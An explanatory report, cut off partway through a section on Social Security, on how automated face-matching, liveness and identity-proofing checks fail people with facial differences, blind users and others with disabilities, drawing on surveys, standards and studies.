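# How automated safety and identity checks treat disabled people

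## How an automated check decides, and where it can fail a genuine person

In an automated safety check, software decides whether to allow, block or flag a person or a piece of content. A job applicant with a facial difference (a visible difference from birth, illness, injury or surgery) faced one when an employer required a criminal-record check before the job could start. The applicant had identification but could not get it through apps such as Yoti and the Post Office's because "they didn't recognize my face as being real or authentic".

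The account is one of 60 responses to a 2024 survey, Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*. The organisation, which campaigns for people with facial differences, does not claim that its respondents are representative, and it could not establish which part of the software failed in a given case. Similar software now decides whether a voice is genuine, whether a website's visitor is human, whether a user is an adult and whether a message is harmful. It works for most people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the error rate of modern face recognition at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings with cooperative users, such as unlocking a phone. Problems arise when people's faces, bodies, voices, writing or ways of using a computer differ from what the designers planned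 for.

### From camera to decision

When someone opens a bank account on their phone, the bank has to establish who they are, a process called identity proofing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical rules on the subject, divide the process into three stages: finding the one person who fits the claimed details, confirming that the documents are genuine, and confirming that they belong to the applicant. In the last stage, software often does two jobs. Face matching compares the applicant's live face with the photograph on the document. Liveness detection tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photo, mask, replayed video or deepfake. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) explains that a bank wants both because the passport portrait establishes what the holder looks like, and the bank also wants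 to know that this person is present now.

Both jobs follow the same sequence. The camera records an image or a short video, which is the input. The software then runs a quality test, looking for a face of the right size, in enough light, at a usable angle and perhaps with the eyes open. If it finds none, it requests another attempt. A model turns whatever passes into a number, the score. In face matching, a high score means that two images closely resemble each other. In liveness detection, it means that the image resembles images of live people. The software decides by comparing the score with a threshold, the value at which the check switches from rejecting to accepting. Recovery follows a rejection, and may be another attempt, another method or help from a member of staff.

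Checks on other material have the same parts. A CAPTCHA, a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, takes in an answer and sometimes the movement of the pointer. A content filter takes in a message and scores it for harm, so in this case a high score blocks the message.

Checks also limit how long a person has and how many times they can try. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in technology, recommends that one verification transaction, which may contain several attempts, take no more than 30 seconds. It gives the example of a device that allows five such transactions before switching to a PIN or password. Thirty seconds may be short for a blind person who is positioning a phone by listening to a screen reader (software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille).

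### Two errors and one threshold

A check can turn away a genuine person or a harmless item (a false rejection), or let through an attacker or a harmful item (a false acceptance). The false rejection rate is the share of genuine cases that the check turns away. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) concluded that systems for recognising people are inherently probabilistic, so designers can make the chance of error small but cannot remove it. For a given piece of software, they can choose which kind of error to have more of.

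Suppose a check gives ten attacks and ten genuine people liveness scores from 0 to 100. The attacks score 5, 11, 16, 22, 28, 35, 41, 49, 55 and 71. The people score 46, 58, 67, 74, 79, 83, 86, 90, 93 and 97. The attacks mostly score low and the people mostly score high, but the two groups overlap between 46 and 71. Anything that scores above a chosen threshold passes.

| Threshold | Genuine people rejected | Attacks accepted |
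|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 57 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 75 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No position of the mark gives zero in both columns. At 57 both rates are 10%, and this shared rate is called the equal error rate. It is convenient for comparing systems, but a service can set its mark elsewhere. A bank worried about theft would move the mark towards 75.

Suppose the two genuine people with the lowest scores, 46 and 58, both have facial paralysis. With the threshold at 57, the false rejection rate is 10% overall, 50% for these two and zero for the other eight. (A real group would have to be much larger than two for its rate to be meaningful.) With the threshold at 75, both fail, along with two of the others. Giving them a lower threshold is a poor solution, because an attacker could claim to belong to the same group. NIST requires a fixed threshold and considers it infeasible to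 set different ones for different demographic groups.

Commercial products differ widely in how often they reject genuine users and how often they accept attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security tested liveness systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, one active system, which requires the user to move, accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users. A passive system, which only analyses the image, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users but accepted 1.7% of attacks. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported on the rally's document checks. One product rejected 0.6% of genuine IDs and accepted 13.8% of fakes, while another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of fakes.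 A system that rejects more genuine users is therefore not necessarily more secure. Adjusting any one piece of software trades one error for the other, but better software can reduce both.

Whoever sets the standard for a check also decides how many false rejections are acceptable. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security set a target of 1% for an earlier round of liveness tests. In the later rally, the minimum standard was 5%, and there was also a stricter goal.

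### Failing before the comparison

In a capture failure, the check never obtains a usable image, recording or input, so it makes no comparison and no threshold applies. One owner of a Google Pixel 9 told Face Equality International that during set-up the phone kept repeating an instruction to tilt the head and chin up. The owner, who has a small, receding jaw, could not satisfy the instruction and now uses a thumbprint or a code. Che observes that people tend to overlook this kind of failure when they discuss accuracy, since software can be exceptionally good at comparing two images once both are usable. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, adds that users must also be able to recover from a failure independently.

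Only some published error rates include capture failures. The FIDO Alliance counts a transaction as a false rejection if every attempt in it ends in capture failure. The false non-match rate, which NIST caps at 1 in 100, covers only completed comparisons, so it leaves out a person whose face never yielded a usable image.

An identity check can reject many genuine users even when its face-matching algorithm is good. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products with 3,991 people in the United States, who photographed their identity cards and faces on their own mobile devices. The best product rejected 10.5% of these genuine users, three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. By comparison, face recognition under good conditions rejects one genuine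 user in 1,000. The rejections could come from image capture, the quality test, the document check, matching or the liveness check, and the study had not yet separated these causes. It excluded people who gave up partway, which may make the rejection rates look lower than they would otherwise be. It also broke the results down by age, gender, race and skin tone but not by disability, so it cannot show whether the products reject disabled users more often, or by how much.

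### Three causes of failure

The most obvious cause of failure is that the check requires an action the person cannot perform, such as blinking, smiling, turning the head, holding a hand steady, speaking a sentence or dragging a puzzle piece across the screen. Acid-attack survivors in India could not blink for a bank's camera. A respondent to the Face Equality International survey has one eye that permanent swelling keeps partly closed, and gets instructions from passport photo booths to open it. Biometric Update's *Dynamic device position key to usability of biometrics, HYPR and MITRE study* describes a trial with 29 participants in which nearly half of those with vision loss could not complete an eye scan, while over 90% of those without a disability found the method usable. The trial was very small, but the mechanism is hardly in doubt, because a person who cannot see the screen has trouble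 lining up an eye with a camera. The required action is often incidental to the check's purpose. A bank uses a blink as evidence that someone is present, but other signs could show this too.

A less visible cause is the set of examples from which the software learned what "genuine" looks like. Developers train a model on images of real people and images of attacks, and a genuine image that differs greatly from the first set may resemble the second. A mask has an unusual texture and does not move as skin usually does, and the same can be true of a scarred or paralysed face. The international vocabulary that FIDO Alliance uses states that attack detection "cannot infer" a person's intent, and that systems cannot always tell an attempt at interference from a presentation that merely fails to conform.

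Buckley, in *Facial Recognition Technology Challenges for People with Facial Differences*, blames training sets made up mostly of "typical" faces. The security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly blames engineers who considered only a narrow range of faces, in *Failures in Face Recognition* (2025). Neither measures a training set, so for any particular product this explanation is inferred from who gets rejected, and the evidence on that is thin. Face Equality International saw hints that people whose conditions alter the way the face moves had more trouble across several technologies, but judged its data insufficient to draw a conclusion.

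The third cause is that the recovery step repeats the original demand, which turns a single failure into exclusion. Someone who cannot blink fails the blink test, and the app gives them the same test again. A person trying to register with a telehealth company told Face Equality International that the software could not match their face to their ID photo and that "there was no human being to help me". They sent in a support ticket and gave up. Minnesota's driving-licence offices, by contrast, allow staff to make exceptions. Their rules reject photographs with closed eyes or an open mouth, but the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Getting your photo taken* says staff can accept such a photograph from someone who is unable to open their eyes or has difficulty closing their mouth.

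A fallback route gives people the main check cannot handle another way to pass. NIST requires identity services to document how they deal with exceptions. It recommends, but does not require, that they provide "trusted referees", trained staff who can decide cases that the standard process cannot. *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the British government's digital identity office found gaps in the alternatives that providers offer to biometric checks.

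### Small failures multiply

Most people face several checks in a row, and failing any one of them is enough to stop them. A hypothetical identity check might have four steps: photographing a document, taking a usable selfie, passing the liveness test and passing the face match. If users pass each step 99% of the time, about 96% complete all four (0.99⁴). In a group that passes each step only 80% of the time, about 41% do. The supplier of any one step could still truthfully report that 80% of this group pass it.

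The multiplication assumes that passing one step is unrelated to passing the next. If the same fifth of the group failed every step, 80% would finish, but only 20% would if a different fifth failed at each step.

Retries help when the cause of failure is temporary, such as poor light or a shaky hand on a bad day. If each attempt at a step has an independent 80% chance of success, allowing one retry per step raises the pass rate for each step to 96% and the completion rate for the whole check to 85%. A person who cannot make the required movement at all will fail however many attempts they get.

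Official limits compound in the same way. NIST allows automated document checks to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and face matching to reject up to 1% of true matches. A service at both limits would reject about 11% of genuine applicants, not counting those rejected by liveness detection. NIST's biometric requirements call for liveness detection to accept fewer than 7% of attacks, but set no limit on the share of genuine people it rejects.

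### Who is affected, and why the checks exist

Face Equality International cites an estimate that 72 million people worldwide have a facial difference, and automated checks can fail people with other disabilities too. A voice check can fail someone who stammers or talks through a speech-generating device. A test for bots can fail someone who works a computer with a single switch. Severity alone does not determine who has problems, since some survey respondents who rated their facial difference as barely noticeable also had trouble.

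Many of the people affected would not appear on any register of disability, and some are affected only at times. One respondent said their iPhone usually worked but had problems at different stages of their healing. Another has an episodic condition, and whether the technology works depends on the state of the condition. A reader of Schneier's blog reported that two systems set up before a fall stopped recognising the injured face, even when only a small bruise remained. Software can also reject the face or voice of someone whose condition is undiagnosed, and a service that grants exceptions only on medical proof will not help them.

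Dropping the checks would expose the same people to other harm. NIST warns that attackers now combine deepfakes with injection attacks, which feed forged video into the system in place of the camera's picture. It lists preventing people from using a fraudulent identity to get benefits as one aim of identity proofing. A disabled person who lives on such a benefit has a great deal to lose if a thief claims it first. Disabled people are also among the targets of the abusive messages that content filters are meant to stop. Buckley suggests, without giving figures, that unreliable recognition may itself make people with facial differences more vulnerable to identity theft. NIST's list of people who may need a trusted referee includes both victims of identity theft and people with disabilities, and some applicants will belong to both groups.

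## Face matching and liveness tests for people with facial differences

Face checks on phones, in banking apps and at border gates follow much the same steps. The software finds a face, marks its features, decides whether the picture is usable, tests for a live person if the service requires it, and compares the face with a stored one. A facial difference can cause trouble at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which step fails. If the liveness test requires a blink, better matching won't help someone who cannot blink. Removing that requirement would help them, but not someone whose face no longer resembles their passport photo.

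There is little direct evidence on how face matching and liveness tests work for people with facial differences. Most researchers who have run face software on people with facial paralysis, burns or jaw surgery did so for a medical purpose, such as grading paralysis or identifying hospital patients. Few of these studies date from 2025 or 2026, and there appear to be no published laboratory tests of liveness detection on such faces. Only users' reports cover the whole identity check from start to finish.

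### Finding the face and its features

A detector first locates the face so that later steps can ignore the background. It can miss parts of a face that are covered by dressings. One respondent to Face Equality International's survey wears gauze held on with flesh-coloured tape, and in video meetings the picture sometimes shows dents where the software has not recognised the taped area as part of the face. Detectors can handle some altered faces. In *Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy*, a study of head and neck cancer patients, one detector found all 140 faces in a set of CT scans. However, scans are easier than selfies because they have no shadows or awkward camera angles.

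The software then places landmarks, which are points on features such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the edges of the lips. Later steps use these points to straighten the face, estimate its pose and measure movements. A model trained on typical faces may misplace them on an unusual one.

*Using Eye Aspect Ratio to Enhance Fast and Objective Assessment* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compared two facial landmark models on 105 patients with facial paralysis. The model trained on ordinary faces misplaced the eye landmarks in 27.6% of patients. The model trained on pictures of paralysed faces did so in 17.1%, but most of the same patients had supplied its training pictures, which gave it an advantage. The worst results came from the most severe cases. Among the 12 patients with the most severe eye paralysis, the ordinary model failed for 7 and the specially trained one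 for 2, based on counts calculated from the reported percentages.

Newer software seems more robust. Heinrich, Volk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Angle Map Analysis of Facial Asymmetry in Peripheral Facial Palsy*, applied Google's MediaPipe, which places 478 landmarks on a face, to 405 sets of nine photographs from 198 people with paralysis on one side of the face. MediaPipe has no special training on paralysed faces, yet it found a face and returned landmarks every time. Those landmarks were not necessarily all accurate, and Heinrich and colleagues warn that extreme asymmetry may still cause local errors. Their asymmetry score averages over 91 pairs of points, which reduces the effect of a mistake at any one of them. A blink test depends on only a few points around each eye, so a mistake at one of them affects the result more.

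### Pose and picture quality

Most checks reject pictures in which the head is at the wrong angle or the face is too small. *A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification* (Jeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital app that tolerated a head turned by up to 40 degrees horizontally but only 15 vertically, and needed at least 30 pixels between the irises.

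Software can estimate how far a head is tilted up or down from the distances between the eyes, nose and chin. On a face with a small, receding jaw, these distances may resemble those of a typical face looking down. That would explain the Pixel 9's repeated instruction to lift the chin, although nobody outside Google can check this.

Facial asymmetry can cause software to measure a head's sideways tilt incorrectly. Heinrich and colleagues found that even small deviations from a level head can substantially distort facial measurements. They levelled their photographs using a line through 20 points down the centre of the face, leaving out the mouth. Software that includes the mouth might detect a tilt when paralysis has only pulled the mouth to one side.

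Tests that check whether the eyes are open cause problems for people with swelling, a drooping eyelid or a missing eye. One survey respondent has to wear sunglasses for an eye condition, and their phone sometimes fails to unlock when they have them on. The usual advice is to take the glasses off, which may be painful for this person.

### Blinks, smiles and head turns

An active liveness test asks for a movement because a printed photograph cannot make one. Feng and colleagues explain a common way to measure blinks, the eye aspect ratio. The software marks six points around an eye, measures the eye's height in two places, and divides the average by its width:

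eye aspect ratio = (height₁ + height₂) ÷ (2 × width)

An eye that is 30 pixels wide and 10 pixels high has a height-to-width ratio of 0.33. As the eye closes, the ratio falls towards zero, and a sharp fall followed by a rise counts as a blink.

Suppose a test requires the ratio to drop below 0.2. A partly paralysed eyelid that narrows the eye from 10 pixels to 7 lowers the ratio only to 0.23, so the software registers no blink. If the other eye closes fully, the person passes if the test accepts either eye or averages the two (about 0.12), but fails if it requires both. Users never see which rule the test applies. Someone with a prosthetic eye may face the same problem if the lid does not close over it. None of these rules helps people who can close neither eye, such as some of the acid-attack survivors whose case led India's Supreme Court to order alternatives.

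The software can also misjudge whether a person's eyes are open at the start of the test. In *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy*, the program confused neutral faces with faces whose eyes were closing. If a blink test records the eyes as closed at the start, it can't detect the fall in the ratio that signals a blink.

Smiles are harder still, because the two halves of a partly paralysed mouth move differently. *Role for 2D image generated 3D face models in the rehabilitation* reports that significant error remained at the mouth when the two sides of patients' faces moved out of step. The study on gestures also describes work by Xu and colleagues, who tested software for recognising six basic emotions on 45 patients. It was right 23.89% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Training it on paralysed faces raised this to 66.58%,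 with lower accuracy for severe paralysis than for mild. Recognising an emotion is harder than detecting a smile, so a smile test would probably do better, but the results show how much the training pictures matter.

Making the test more lenient can make it harder to use as well as less secure. A survey respondent tried playAbility, a program that turns facial gestures into game controls. It detected several slight gestures in the respondent's resting face, including a mouth moved to the right and a partly closed eye. The respondent could lower the program's sensitivity, but then had to exaggerate each expression for it to register.

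Any single movement that a liveness test requires will be impossible for some people. Turning the head, for example, doesn't use the facial muscles, so it may suit someone with Moebius syndrome, a condition present from birth that usually paralyses both sides of the face. But it may exclude someone whose neck is stiff from burns or surgery.

### Tests that only analyse the image

Che lists depth, skin texture, and the way light from the screen reflects off the face as signs that passive tests can use. A passive test removes the problem for people whose only obstacle is the required blink or smile. People with unusual skin or face shapes may still have trouble, because the software compares them with the live faces it learned from.

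Depth is probably the least troublesome of the three, because a photograph or screen is flat and nearly every face has relief, whatever its shape. *Depth accuracy of the RealSense F200* reports that a cheap depth camera measured the paralysed and healthy sides of the face about equally well in 34 people with paralysis on one side, at rest and during five movements. The average error was 1.46 mm on the paralysed side and 1.48 mm on the healthy side, and the difference was not statistically significant in any pose. Liveness software could still reject an accurately measured face because of its shape, for example if someone has lost part of the nose or jaw.

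Texture checks are riskier because software that looks for masks learns that live skin has pores, fine lines and small variations in colour. Scars, skin grafts and heavy camouflage make-up can lack these, and a silicone prosthesis is often made of the same material as a realistic mask. In tests based on reflected light, the screen shows a sequence of colours and the camera records how the face reflects them. Scar tissue and prostheses may reflect light differently from other skin. Che reports on one such product, made by iProov, whose laboratory certificate has no separate results for people with facial differences. The light can also be a barrier. One survey respondent has trouble with Zoom because the brightness "hurts and burns skin", and a flashing screen held close to the face may be worse.

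Passive tests also tell users less about why they failed. A person who fails a blink test knows they had to blink and can explain the problem to a helpline. A respondent who tried to open a bank account learned only that the app "would not approve that I was human".

### Comparing two pictures of a changing face

Face-matching software uses a model to turn each of two pictures into a long list of numbers, then measures how far apart the two lists are. A small distance suggests that the pictures show the same person. A facial difference that looks the same in both pictures need not increase the distance, and it may make the face easier to tell from others. One respondent says the iPhone's photo app sorts pictures of them more accurately than pictures of other people, "probably because my birthmark makes me stand out".

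Changes in appearance between the two pictures cause more difficulty. Another respondent says their photo app "thinks I am about five different people", and believes this is partly because of haircuts. Someone who usually covers a birthmark with make-up finds that their phone does not recognise them when the birthmark is uncovered. Others describe facial asymmetry that gets worse over the years.

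The most encouraging result comes from Jeon and colleagues, who tested their app on 62 children in plastic surgery, a department that mainly treats burns and birth defects. Staff photographed each child at registration and then checked the child's identity about four times, in different parts of the hospital. All 30 outpatients matched every time. So did 31 of the 32 who came for surgery, even though nearly all of them were under anaesthetic in the operating theatre. The app failed to match the remaining child, whose face was under a compression bandage after the operation.

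An unconscious child cannot blink on request, so the result shows that matching is separate from active liveness detection. The test was also favourable because trained staff held the camera, the stored picture was usually no more than a day or so old, and the matching engine came from a company that employed one of the authors. By contrast, a passport photograph may be several years old, and its owner has to take the selfie alone.

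Results after jaw surgery are less clear. ENT & Audiology News summarises a study by Rozatto and colleagues of 24 patients, half with a receding lower jaw and half with a projecting one. The software's results for neutral expressions did not differ significantly between the two groups, but results for smiling faces differed significantly among the patients with a projecting jaw. If that holds more widely, a neutral photograph is safer after surgery, but the sample was small and the result depends on one program. *Facial Recognition Software Use on Surgically Altered Faces*, a systematic review, describes surgical change as a challenge for matching algorithms and covers several methods meant to overcome it. *A Clinical Trial Evaluating the Efficacy of Deep Learning-Based Facial Recognition* leaves the effect of illness and treatment on matching scores to future research.

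The available evidence on Down syndrome concerns software that estimates gender and age from faces, not face matching or liveness tests. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial tools, Amazon's Rekognition and ClarifAI, on 200 faces of people with the syndrome and 200 of people without it. Both tools placed some adults with Down syndrome in the age ranges of children.

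Strict confidence thresholds, which identity checks also use, can widen the gap in gender classification accuracy between people with Down syndrome and others. Both tools correctly classified 85% of the males with Down syndrome, against 94% (Rekognition) and 97% (ClarifAI) of the other males. For sensitive uses, Amazon recommends accepting only answers with at least 99% confidence. At that threshold, Rekognition gave a correct answer for 66% of the males with Down syndrome and 90% of the others, so the gap grew from 9 percentage points to 24. ClarifAI's gap grew only from 12 points to 15, and among females Rekognition did marginally better on those with the syndrome. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers took the Down syndrome pictures from web searches and stock-photo sites and chose the others from the better pictures in a research collection of famous people.

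### What users report

The broadest evidence from users is still Face Equality International's survey. The organisation opened it in late 2024 for a little over a month, advertised it through its own social media channels and those of some member organisations and activists, and offered no payment. Respondents had to be over 18 and have a facial difference themselves. The survey received 60 usable responses, six of them partial, and most came from the UK and the US. Respondents' conditions included scars, birthmarks, craniofacial conditions, paralysis and reconstruction after cancer. 77% of respondents said their face looked asymmetric, and 58% said their condition affected how it moved.

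The survey asked how often each technology worked, and the percentages refer to people who had tried it.

| Technology | Never | Occasionally | Sometimes | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| Apps that sort photos by person | 4% | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Banking and similar secure apps | 14% | 4% | 29% | 21% |
| Unlocking a phone | 8% | 14% | 16% | 19% |

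Phones look better when the 43% who said that unlocking usually worked are added to the last column. Face Equality International ranked the technologies by the sum of the first three columns, which is 58% for e-gates, just under half for banking apps and 38% for phones. Banking apps, however, have the largest share of users for whom the technology never works.

On social media, 32% of respondents who had tried to upload pictures or videos of their face had run into difficulties. Some platforms put a content warning on the picture, and one respondent was told that their skin condition was not suitable for under-18s. In such cases the software detected the face but treated it as harmful content.

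The sample is not representative, since respondents chose to take part and people with bad experiences had more reason to. The survey had no comparison group, so it does not show how much better e-gates work for everyone else. It gives percentages but not the number of people they are based on. The percentages are consistent with as few as 26 e-gate users and 28 banking app users, in which case "4%" is one person. Respondents often did not know whether their face or an ordinary technical fault had caused a failure.

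The possible link with altered facial movement needs proper testing. Face Equality International suggests that liveness tests may require movements that people with altered facial movement cannot make, or that the software may have trouble matching pictures of a face that moves unusually. In the survey, people with skin conditions also seemed less satisfied with many uses of the technology. Texture tests that reject them could explain this, but respondents also reported trouble with photo-sorting apps, which do not need a liveness test.

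### Passport gates

An e-gate compares the traveller's face with the image stored in the passport's chip. The British government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, lists many reasons why a gate may not open, including a change in the traveller's appearance since the photograph, keeping glasses on, looking away from the screen, a damaged chip, a faulty gate, or officers wanting to make further enquiries. It does not mention facial differences. It says staff may not always be able to explain a refusal, for reasons of national security. Border Force also declined, in a published letter, to disclose how the gates' security arrangements work, so a traveller with a facial difference who fails repeatedly has little chance of finding out why.

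If an e-gate fails to match someone's face, a nearby officer can check them instead, a fallback that many apps lack. This gets people across the border, but survey respondents still describe difficulties. One gets nervous before every border crossing, expecting the gate to fail and the officer to comment on their face or ask what happened to it. This person asks friends to go through the gates afterwards, so that the friends are still on the same side if help is needed. At a US airport, an agent called over a colleague for a second opinion on whether a respondent's face matched their ID. Another respondent reports long delays at quiet times, when few officers are on duty because the gates normally handle the checks.

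### Why a phone accepts a face that a bank rejects

One survey respondent had few problems with banking apps that relied on the iPhone's Face ID. Then a bank required a separate facial registration. Its system could not recognise the respondent's face, so they could not make transfers.

When an app relies on Face ID, the phone examines the face and the app receives just the result. The phone only has to confirm that the person holding it is the one who set it up, and it compares the face with a record made by its own camera. A bank that runs its own check may have to compare a selfie with a small document photograph from years ago. It also has to reject forgeries from anyone with an internet connection, whereas an attacker needs to have the phone in hand to attack Face ID.

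Che explains that Face ID also uses depth information and adapts as a face changes, and that after a substantial change, such as shaving off a full beard, it may ask for the passcode before updating its record. The same process might help Face ID keep recognizing someone recovering from surgery, though Apple gives no figures on how reliably it does so. If it fails, the owner can still unlock the phone with the passcode, which Apple requires before anyone can set up Face ID.

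Setting up Face ID normally involves moving the head in a circle while the camera records it from several angles. According to Apple's *Change Face ID and attention settings on iPad*, people who cannot do this can choose "Accessibility Options" and keep their head still. Apple says Face ID remains secure but "requires more consistency" afterwards, so the main drawback is the inconvenience of having to hold the device at much the same angle each time.

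The other setting does affect security. Face ID normally unlocks the device only if the owner's eyes are open and looking at the screen, which is a problem for people whose eyes do not open fully or do not point the same way. Owners can switch off this requirement, which Apple describes as "an additional level of security", but someone could then unlock the phone by holding it up to the owner's face while they sleep. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says the requirement is off by default for people who turn on VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, when they first set up the phone.

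Owners can make these choices without proving a disability, and they accept the extra risk only for their own device. A bank opening an account cannot offer the same choice, because a thief using a stolen identity would pick the easier setting and the victim would bear the loss.

Banks have more flexibility with existing customers, whom they can identify in other ways. Buckley suggests fingerprints or voice recognition as alternatives, but these do not suit everyone either. One survey respondent has given up on face checks for banking, cannot use fingerprint recognition, and dreads losing the remaining methods. Face recognition locked another respondent out of a bank account. The bank restored access, but switching the feature off took a request to its head office.

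## Identity proofing for people who cannot complete the capture steps

Blind people can struggle to take the pictures that identity-checking software compares, even when their faces would match their passport photographs. To open an online account with the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, people have to upload a picture of an identity document and take a selfie. They do this through Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, or ID.me, a private one. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed blind and low-vision people about checks like these and collected Reddit posts on the subject.

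### Taking pictures without seeing the screen

The first step is usually to photograph an identity document. The card has to be in focus, the right way round and inside a frame on the screen, which a sighted person manages by watching the preview. One blind man told Oommen and Sharma that he photographs his card at elbow height to steady the camera, then runs the picture through text-recognition software to check that it shows the side with his details before submitting it. This works for him, but it adds steps, and the service may still reject a picture with readable text.

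Another participant did not reach that step because every picture of their card failed the automated quality test. The service gave them no usable explanation and no other way to continue, which left them without access to their benefit letters and notifications.

Taking the selfie poses the same problem as photographing the card. The man who checks his photographs with text recognition found Apple's Face ID, which guides the user's head into position with sounds and vibrations, much better than ID.me, which relies on visual cues and required sighted help. Oommen and Sharma conclude that the important thing in a face check is guidance people can hear or feel. That is plausible, but only one participant made the comparison, and ID.me, unlike Face ID, also needs a picture of a document. Better spoken guidance for the selfie would not have helped the person whose card photographs kept failing.

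Some apps also read the chip in a passport, which requires holding the phone against the passport. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login app* accessibility statement lists known faults in the British government's identity app. On iPhones, a screen reader does not read the instructions for scanning the chip in a logical order. Its focus, the point on the page from which it reads, can stay on the previous screen, and it does not announce some controls. The developers last tested the app in September 2025 and updated the list a year later. The statement includes no estimate of how many people these faults prevent from finishing.

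### Codes that expire and errors nobody announces

Many services send a one-time code during sign-in. In *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore*, O'Connor, an accessibility consultant and a leader in the National Federation of the Blind, describes how a blind bank customer's screen reader may read the message aloud. It reads the sender's five-digit number as a quantity in the tens of thousands, then, without pausing, reads the code as another very large number. O'Connor notes that experienced users learn to have the digits read one at a time, but people who have recently lost their sight may not know how.

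One of Oommen and Sharma's participants asked for a code, left the page to find it in her email, and had to enter all her details again when she came back. Submitting them produced a new code, which left her "in a loop". Another participant wonders every month whether she has logged in, because nothing confirms it. A third has to turn off the screen reader to find the signature box, sign without knowing where the mark is going, and turn the screen reader back on. The signature often fails to register, and the participant sometimes has to ask a sighted stranger for help through a live assistance app.

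### Limited hand use and cognitive disability

Someone with a tremor may not be able to hold a card or phone still enough to capture an image. Little research examines how people with limited hand use get through identity proofing, and the nearest evidence is about logging in to their own devices. Lewis and Venkatasubramanian (2021), in *I...Got my Nose-Print. But it Wasn’t Accurate*, interviewed eight American adults with limited use of their arms or hands. One used a tablet controlled by eye movements and another worked a computer with a toe. Most relied on passwords and PINs, and two had switched off the login on all their devices. One of the two had found both passwords and biometrics very difficult and also wanted a changing group of caregivers to have access.

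People can't switch off a government's identity check as they can the lock on their own tablet. The check is also harder to complete, since it may require holding up a card and pointing a camera at it. Lewis and Venkatasubramanian recruited many of their participants through a charity that supplies assistive technology, so other people with similar impairments may have less equipment and less practice with it.

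Typing and using a keyboard can also cause problems. According to the Government Digital Service, voice control can insert spaces into a security code, and the app rejects the code unless the user removes them. People using an external keyboard may be told to "touch and hold" a link, but there is no standard way to do that with a keyboard. O'Connor points out that a person with dyslexia can easily transpose the digits of a six-digit code. Banks that block pasting into login fields also block the password managers that many people with memory problems depend on.

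Services often offer questions about a person's financial history or records as an alternative to the camera. These suit some people who cannot take a picture but are difficult for someone with a poor memory. Companies House, which keeps the British company register, acknowledges in its *equality impact assessment for identity verification* (2026) that such questions can be a problem. Since November 2025 the law has required it to verify the identity of company directors, most of whom use GOV.UK One Login. The One Login team is developing another alternative that lets people prove who they are by logging in to their bank account.

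About 75% of attempts through One Login succeed. Companies House gives no separate figure for disabled people, although blind and partially sighted users stood out among those who contacted it about accessibility. Some attempts may also fail because the person has no suitable document. Disabled people are less likely than others to hold photo ID, and complaints to Companies House suggest this is partly because some of them seldom travel or drive.

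A video call with a member of staff can help people who cannot complete the standard identity check. O'Connor describes a young person with a developmental disability who could not have managed the standard process for claiming Social Security benefits, but completed it on a video call with an ID.me employee. One of Oommen and Sharma's participants had a similar call with another company and said the option is "almost never available". The participant knew of nothing like it at Social Security, even though ID.me is one of the agency's two sign-in services. Either ID.me's video option was not available to this person or they never learned of it.

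### What the posts and interviews can support

Oommen and Sharma searched five Reddit forums on Social Security, disability, personal finance and legal advice. They collected 1,091 entries and kept 219 posts, which they sorted into seven themes. They then counted how many interview participants had raised each theme.

| Theme | Reddit posts (of 219) | Participants (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fraud | 91 | 11 |
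| Login failures | 52 | 13 |
| Inaccessible verification | 34 | 9 |
| Administrative delays and errors | 22 | 5 |
| Distrust of the system | 13 | 10 |
| Screen-reader and CAPTCHA barriers | 4 | 5 |
| AI and emerging threats | 3 | 10 |

The Reddit column is weak evidence about blindness. Only four posts, about 2%, concern screen readers or CAPTCHAs. The search terms included "social security overpayment" and "social security delay", and Oommen and Sharma quote posts from a person refused disability benefits and a person the agency had wrongly recorded as dead. They accept that failed uploads and loops of expiring codes also happen to sighted people, but say that blind people suffer more from them. This is likely, but the posts cannot establish it because there is no comparison group. The reported percentages also imply about 200 posts instead of 219.

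The interviews are more informative, though the number of participants is unclear. Oommen and Sharma list 16 people, 11 totally blind and five with some light perception, but elsewhere give the number as 13. Three of the 16 reported no difficulties of their own. Excluding them would give 13 and would help explain why every participant in the table had trouble logging in, but Oommen and Sharma do not say whether they did this. They also attribute almost the same words about a Social Security office to two different people. The interviews are good evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often.

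### How Social Security changed its rules

Until 2025, people could change the bank account that received their benefits by phoning the Social Security Administration and answering questions about themselves. Thieves had become good at finding the answers. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, reported that the agency's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, put losses from direct-deposit fraud at over $100 million a year.

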